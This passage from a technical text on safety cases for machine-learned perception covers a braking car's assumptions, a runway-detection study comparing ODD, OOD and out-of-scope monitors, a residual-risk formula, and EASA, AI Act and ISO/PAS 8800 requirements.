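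### A safety argument for the braking car

For the braking car, the claim might be that a car travelling at 100 km/h, 100 m from a stationary obstacle, stops before reaching it. The claim depends on at least five assumptions. The alarm counts in the table are from the 2024 memory monitor.

| Assumption | Check during driving | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A1. The obstacle is a car | Memory monitor | Alarm in 27 of 27 bicycle recordings |
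| A2. Rain stays within the training range | Memory monitor, rain sensor | Alarm in 74 of 74 recordings |
| A3. It is day, without fog or snow | Memory monitor, clock, light sensor | Alarm in 27 of 27 recordings each for night, fog and snow |
| A4. The road allows a deceleration of 8 m/s² | Wheel sensors | None, because the simulated rain changes only the image |
| A5. After an alarm, the fallback brakes in time | Timing records | Average delays for the alarm, none for the brakes |

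While A1 to A3 hold, the accuracy of the distance network supports the claim. If one of them fails, the argument relies on the monitor to raise an alarm and on a fallback that brakes without using the distance estimate.

An alarm in 27 of 27 recordings shows, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor misses fewer than 10.5% of cyclists, because a monitor with that miss rate would still pass the test one time in twenty. For heavy rain, the limit is about 4%. To support a miss rate below 1%, the designer would need 299 recordings without a miss, with varied roads, light and bicycles. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports a harder test of a different monitor, whose training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles at an airport. The test added 1,135 images of people, and the AUROC was only about 0.85.

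The designer can work out how much delay A5 allows. Braking at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h, the car needs 48 m to stop. If a person can first make out the cyclist in frame 20, as Yang and colleagues assumed, the car is about 72 m away at that point. That leaves 24 m, or 17 frames, for the alarm, the switch and the brakes. A six-frame window fits within this limit, but the designer can't conclude from an average delay that every alarm will fit too.

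On a wet road where the car decelerates at 4 m/s², it needs 96 m to stop, so the argument fails even with a perfect monitor. If the alarm takes 0.3 seconds, the car can stop within 72 m only from speeds up to about 82 km/h. The safety case therefore needs a lower speed limit for rain, and experiments on images alone would not show this.

### Linking an alarm to an assumption

A score alone shows only that one of A1 to A3 may be false. A compact red patch on a cyclist suggests that A1 is false. Differences spread over the whole picture suggest that A2 or A3 is false, and the rain sensor or the clock can help determine which.

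UL, a safety certification company, gives a similar example in its description of the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800. If the training data lack a kind of animal, the animal's appearance on the road is the *triggering condition*, and the underlying fault is an incomplete specification of the data. Tracing the fault to the specification matters for the braking car too, because if the specification requires only images of cars, collecting more images to the same specification will not add cyclists.

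Suppose a fleet records 100 alarms in a month. Engineers use the explanations to attribute 60 to billboards and 30 to cyclists, but can't identify the cause of the other 10. The billboards don't contradict A1, so the engineers only need to add them to the memories and the calibration set. The cyclists show that A1 is often false on these roads. The company must either keep its cars off these roads or collect images of cyclists, retrain the distance network and change the argument. The ten unexplained alarms deserve the most attention, because they may reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as that the lens is clean.

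If an engineer adds the cyclist images to the memories but doesn't retrain the distance network, the alarms will stop even though the car still hits cyclists. Engineers should add new kinds of scene to the memories only after tests show that the distance network handles them.

The alarm record also leaves out every shift that the monitor missed. Engineers can partly correct for this by examining a random sample of frames that raised no alarm.

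### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues measured how much an ODD monitor, an OOD monitor and an out-of-model-scope monitor each contribute to the same task. In this task, a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, draws a box around the runway in an image from a landing aircraft. The ODD requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must also be inside a *landing cone*, which extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on the aircraft's descent angle and attitude.

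The training images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. After removing those outside the cone, Dario and colleagues had 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. They kept each runway in one set because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have leaked information between the sets. The test set has 2,212 images of 79 further runways, and some of these images are outside the ODD.

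The three monitors run in series:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the cone. It can't check the weather, because the dataset doesn't record it.
- The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training data.
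- The out-of-scope monitor uses boxes like those of Henzinger and colleagues, built from the values in the detector's last layer for correct detections.

An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws a wrong box. To be correct, the area shared by the drawn box and the true one must be at least 70% of the area they cover together. Three measures then describe a monitor, each as a share of all images:

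Safety gain = errors rejected / all images

Residual hazard = errors accepted / all images

Availability cost = correct results rejected / all images

The first two add up to the detector's error rate, 20.2%. Every image contains one runway, so the detector's published recall of 78.1% implies an error rate of at least 21.9%. The recall and the 20.2% error rate may therefore come from different settings. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

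| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD and out-of-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD and out-of-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
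| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors catch about half of the errors, but 17.7% of the images they accept are still errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three random monitors with the same rejection rates would together have a safety gain of about 8.6%, not far below the measured 9.7%. A monitor that rejected images at random would score 20% in the last column. The ODD and OOD monitors barely exceed that, so only the out-of-scope monitor is clearly better than chance at singling out errors.

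This comparison somewhat understates the ODD monitor's performance. A safety case does not cover an aircraft outside the cone, so rejecting an image taken there is correct even if the detector finds the runway.

In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the images in five ways, at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The figures here are shares of all images.

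| Corruption | Detector errors | OOD: errors caught | OOD: availability cost | Out-of-scope: errors caught | Out-of-scope: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under noise by rejecting almost every image. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the OOD monitor rejected only 19% of these images, the same share as in the first test. The blur probably left all four image properties within their usual ranges.

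The out-of-scope monitor caught 20% of the detector's errors on the original images but only 6% under strong noise. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the detector's network and is therefore sensitive to the same disturbances. The design may add to the problem, because the monitor examines the values behind each box the detector draws. If noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box, the monitor has nothing to examine.

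The monitors also differ in how specifically they can identify a problem. The ODD monitor can report that the aircraft is 4.6 degrees to the side when the limit is 4, and the OOD monitor can identify an image property such as brightness. The out-of-scope monitor can report only that some network values left their usual range. Because the monitors run in series, a foggy image from outside the cone would be recorded only as outside the cone. Engineers could detect the fog by running all three monitors on the recorded images afterwards.

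Dario and colleagues conclude that the system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use. With all three monitors, the system rejects 41% of the images in the first test.

### A calculation of the remaining risk

A safety case has to combine detection and fallback into one estimate of risk. Let λ be the number of dangerous shifts per hour, meaning those in which the learned controller would crash without help. Let m be the probability that the monitor misses the shift or reacts too late, and F the probability that the fallback succeeds after a timely alarm. The expected number of collisions per hour is:

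R = λ [m + (1 − m)(1 − F)]

The inputs here are invented. With one dangerous shift in 1,000 hours, m = 1% and F = 99%, R is 0.00002, or one collision in about 50,000 hours. The monitor and fallback together reduce the collision rate by a factor of 50. The tests described above would not support this figure for cyclists, because they are consistent with a miss rate of up to 10.5%, which would give one collision in about 8,800 hours.

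The calculation is also wrong if the failures share a cause. Suppose one dangerous shift in ten is of a kind the monitor always misses, such as the double-size car from the concept-shift test. Even if the monitor misses only 1% of the others, m rises to 10.9%. Similarly, if the fallback uses the same camera as the learned controller, it might work in only half of the shifts.

| Case | Missed shifts | Fallback succeeds | Hours per collision |
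|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | – | 1,000 |
| Unrelated failures | 1% | 99% | 50,000 |
| One shift in ten is invisible to the monitor | 10.9% | 99% | 8,500 |
| Fallback shares the camera | 1% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Both problems | 10.9% | 50% | 1,800 |

In the last two cases a better monitor would hardly help, because the fallback causes most of the collisions. A second monitor may also add less than expected. If two monitors each miss 1% of shifts independently, they both miss the same shift 0.01% of the time. If the second misses half of the shifts that the first misses, this rises to 0.5%, which is 50 times higher. The designer has to measure how often both monitors miss the same shift, using shifts that make the controller fail.

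The formula leaves out false alarms, which can also cause collisions. If the monitor raises 120 false alarms an hour, the upper estimate from earlier, and one needless stop in a million causes a collision, false alarms would cause one collision in about 8,300 hours. That is six times the risk that remains from missed shifts and failed fallbacks when failures are unrelated. Lowering the threshold to catch more cyclists could therefore make the car less safe overall.

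### Assuring the monitor itself

A monitor used in a safety case usually depends on data too, so the case needs evidence for the monitor as well as the controller. The designer has to state the monitor's highest acceptable miss rate, delay and false-alarm rate, and then test it on recordings not used to choose its settings. Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify a model before deployment, on data that its developers did not use for training. By the same standard, the 2022 rain results of Yang and colleagues would not count as final evidence.

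The memory monitor has a practical advantage in a safety case because an engineer can look through its 145 stored images and remove any that are mislabelled or damaged, which nobody can do with an autoencoder's weights. But the images show only what the monitor treats as familiar, so engineers still have to measure its miss rate through tests.

OOD detection can also support a safety case before deployment. Engineers can compare new test drives with the training data to find gaps, and Hodge and colleagues note that OOD detection can serve as an acceptance criterion for software. For deployment, they call for a monitoring strategy to check that the design assumptions remain valid, and an update strategy that sets out the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact, and how to correct the problem.

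They also warn that traditional safety assurance requires most safety knowledge in advance, although designers may not fully know the environment. Some data are too dangerous or expensive to collect. A monitor can have the same gap as the controller if the designer tests it only on anticipated shifts.

Retraining the controller can invalidate the evidence for the monitor. A monitor that reads the network's internal values needs new boxes, because the same neuron may respond to something else after retraining. A monitor that compares images may keep working, but its alarms for cyclists are needless if the network has learned to handle them. The new controller may also brake earlier or later, so the car reaches different positions and the camera records different images. Replaying old recordings can't test this, so the designer has to rerun at least part of the simulation. The safety case should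 therefore identify the network, memories, calibration set and thresholds as one version, and require new tests when any of them changes.

### Guidance and binding rules

The most detailed requirements for monitoring and explanation come from aviation. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 of March 2024, is guidance that sets objectives for an *applicant*, the company seeking approval. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. It should also monitor its outputs and its confidence in them, and the applicant should ensure the results are recorded. The records should allow investigators to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation and follow trends. Engineers could recompute a heat map from a recorded frame if they also keep the version of the memories the monitor used.

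The paper calls for training users to respond to the monitor's outputs and giving them timely information about unsafe operating conditions. An applicant should ensure that explanations are valid, which would require tests like those described earlier for heat maps. EASA sees no need for or benefit from real-time explanations in time-critical situations. When people and the system work as a team in abnormal situations, the system should share a diagnosis that includes the root cause. It should also be able to distinguish its own faulty output from unreliable input, which most of the monitors in the runway and braking experiments cannot do.

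The guidance also requires evidence that the data cover the whole ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, describe this as proof that there are no critical gaps in coverage. The landing cone has six parameters, so dividing each into ten ranges gives a million combinations. The 6,410 training images could cover at most 0.64% of them. An applicant therefore needs either an argument for why the detector should work on inputs between the training examples, or a monitor that detects inputs falling in the gaps.

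EASA is turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a person present.

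The AI Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024. According to EASA, Article 108 of the Act amends Europe's basic aviation regulation, and authorities must apply the Act consistently with existing aviation safety rules. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Prompt Media's *UE vrea să simplifice normele privind IA* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for areas such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. When detailed AI rules for aircraft will apply also depends on EASA's rulemaking.

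ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in safety-related systems of series-production vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. All About Industries reports that clause 14 of the specification calls for continuous safety monitoring in operation, including field data, anomaly detection and controlled updates. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case and leaves the choice of monitor to the developer.

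The American recalls are based on binding law, which requires a manufacturer to report and remedy a safety defect. That duty applies whether or not the manufacturer had a monitor, and it begins only once someone has found the defect.
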